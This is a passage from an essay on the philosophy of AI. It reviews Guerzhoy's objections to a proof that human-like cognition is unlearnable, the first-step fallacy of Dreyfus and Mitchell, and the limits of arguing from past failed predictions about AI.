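2. Suppose Ingenia had a fast method that worked on any set of examples. She could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
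3. If her method produced a program that beat guessing, the labels would be predictable. If it didn't, they wouldn't be.
4. Her method would therefore solve the intractable problem quickly, so no such method exists.

(Like most results of this kind, it depends on the widely believed but unproved assumption that certain problems have no fast solution.)

Guerzhoy mainly objects to the words "any set of examples". The proof allows examples from any source that a fast program can imitate, including a code designed to hide its input. Human behaviour is much more regular, as when a person choosing a chess move follows the rules of chess. A method could therefore learn from what people do and still fail on the examples in the proof. The argument shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program can imitate, which computer scientists have known in some form since the 1980s.

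He also points out that replacing "human behaviour" with "photographs and their labels" wouldn't change the mathematics. The proof would then show that a network can't learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, though networks have done so successfully since 2012. It would even show that a program can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any procedure, including encryption, so some human behaviour must be too hard to learn. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper for long procedures, and learning becomes easier if the examples include what they write down. Prediction may be impossible if a secret key is left out, but we would learn nothing interesting about human cognition from that. A repaired proof would also need to define "human-like" exactly and allow for the assumptions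 built into real learning methods, such as those in image networks.

These objections seem decisive against the proof as it stands. They don't show that a machine *can* learn human-like cognition, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that they do.

### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus thought that optimists made a characteristic mistake too, which he called the first-step fallacy, a term he borrowed from Bar-Hillel. They believed that AI research had been "inching along a continuum" towards real intelligence, so that any improvement counted as progress. His brother Stuart compared this to a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon. Success on a bounded task, such as chess, doesn't show that the next task is of the same kind.

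Mitchell made this the first of four fallacies that she thought led people to expect human-level AI too soon:

1. Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. People called Deep Blue, IBM's quiz program Watson and GPT-3 steps towards general AI.
2. What is easy for people is easy for machines. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that engineers could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, either then or soon. Mitchell thought this vastly underestimated how much unconscious perception goes into such tasks.
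3. Names describe what programs do. McDermott had warned in 1976 that a programmer who calls a procedure "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands, and suggested calling it "G0034" instead. Mitchell applied this to tests. A program can beat people on the "General Language Understanding Evaluation" by finding shortcuts, without understanding language in general.
4. Intelligence is all in the brain, so a machine could have it without a body or emotions.

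The fourth is the disputed theory discussed earlier, not a plain error in reasoning. The warning about names is useful to both sides, because "world model" and "learning on the job" are names too. A machine may lack what a critic means by one of them but have something else that serves the same function.

The best reply to the first-step fallacy is that some successes carry over to other tasks. Deep Blue's methods were of almost no use outside chess, but networks trained to predict text improved at translation, conversation and pronoun problems at the same time, and further training made them good at mathematics. GPT-3 was a real step towards the conversational ability that Mitchell had thought would be so hard for machines.

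This reply has limits, because the same models still struggle with housework and with choosing a direction for research. We have to check in each case whether the same method works on the new task without much new human effort, because we can't tell in advance from the monkey comparison or a rising line on a graph whether one success will lead to another.

It is a similar mistake to treat the record of failed predictions as evidence that a particular machine is possible. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) criticises people who call some future AI impossible, because many things that AI does today would have seemed impossible a generation ago. That is a fair reason to distrust confident claims of impossibility, even allowing for people's tendency to remember the ones that turned out wrong. The paper also says that sceptics have weak grounds for using the past to predict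 the future of AI, and the same caution applies to the paper's own use of the past.

Past failures of the argument from a missing mechanism do not show that any given capability will arrive, or when. A reader who noticed the gap in Dreyfus's argument in 1965 could have concluded that a digital computer might one day beat the world chess champion, but could not have predicted when, or that machines would still not have taken over housework sixty years later.
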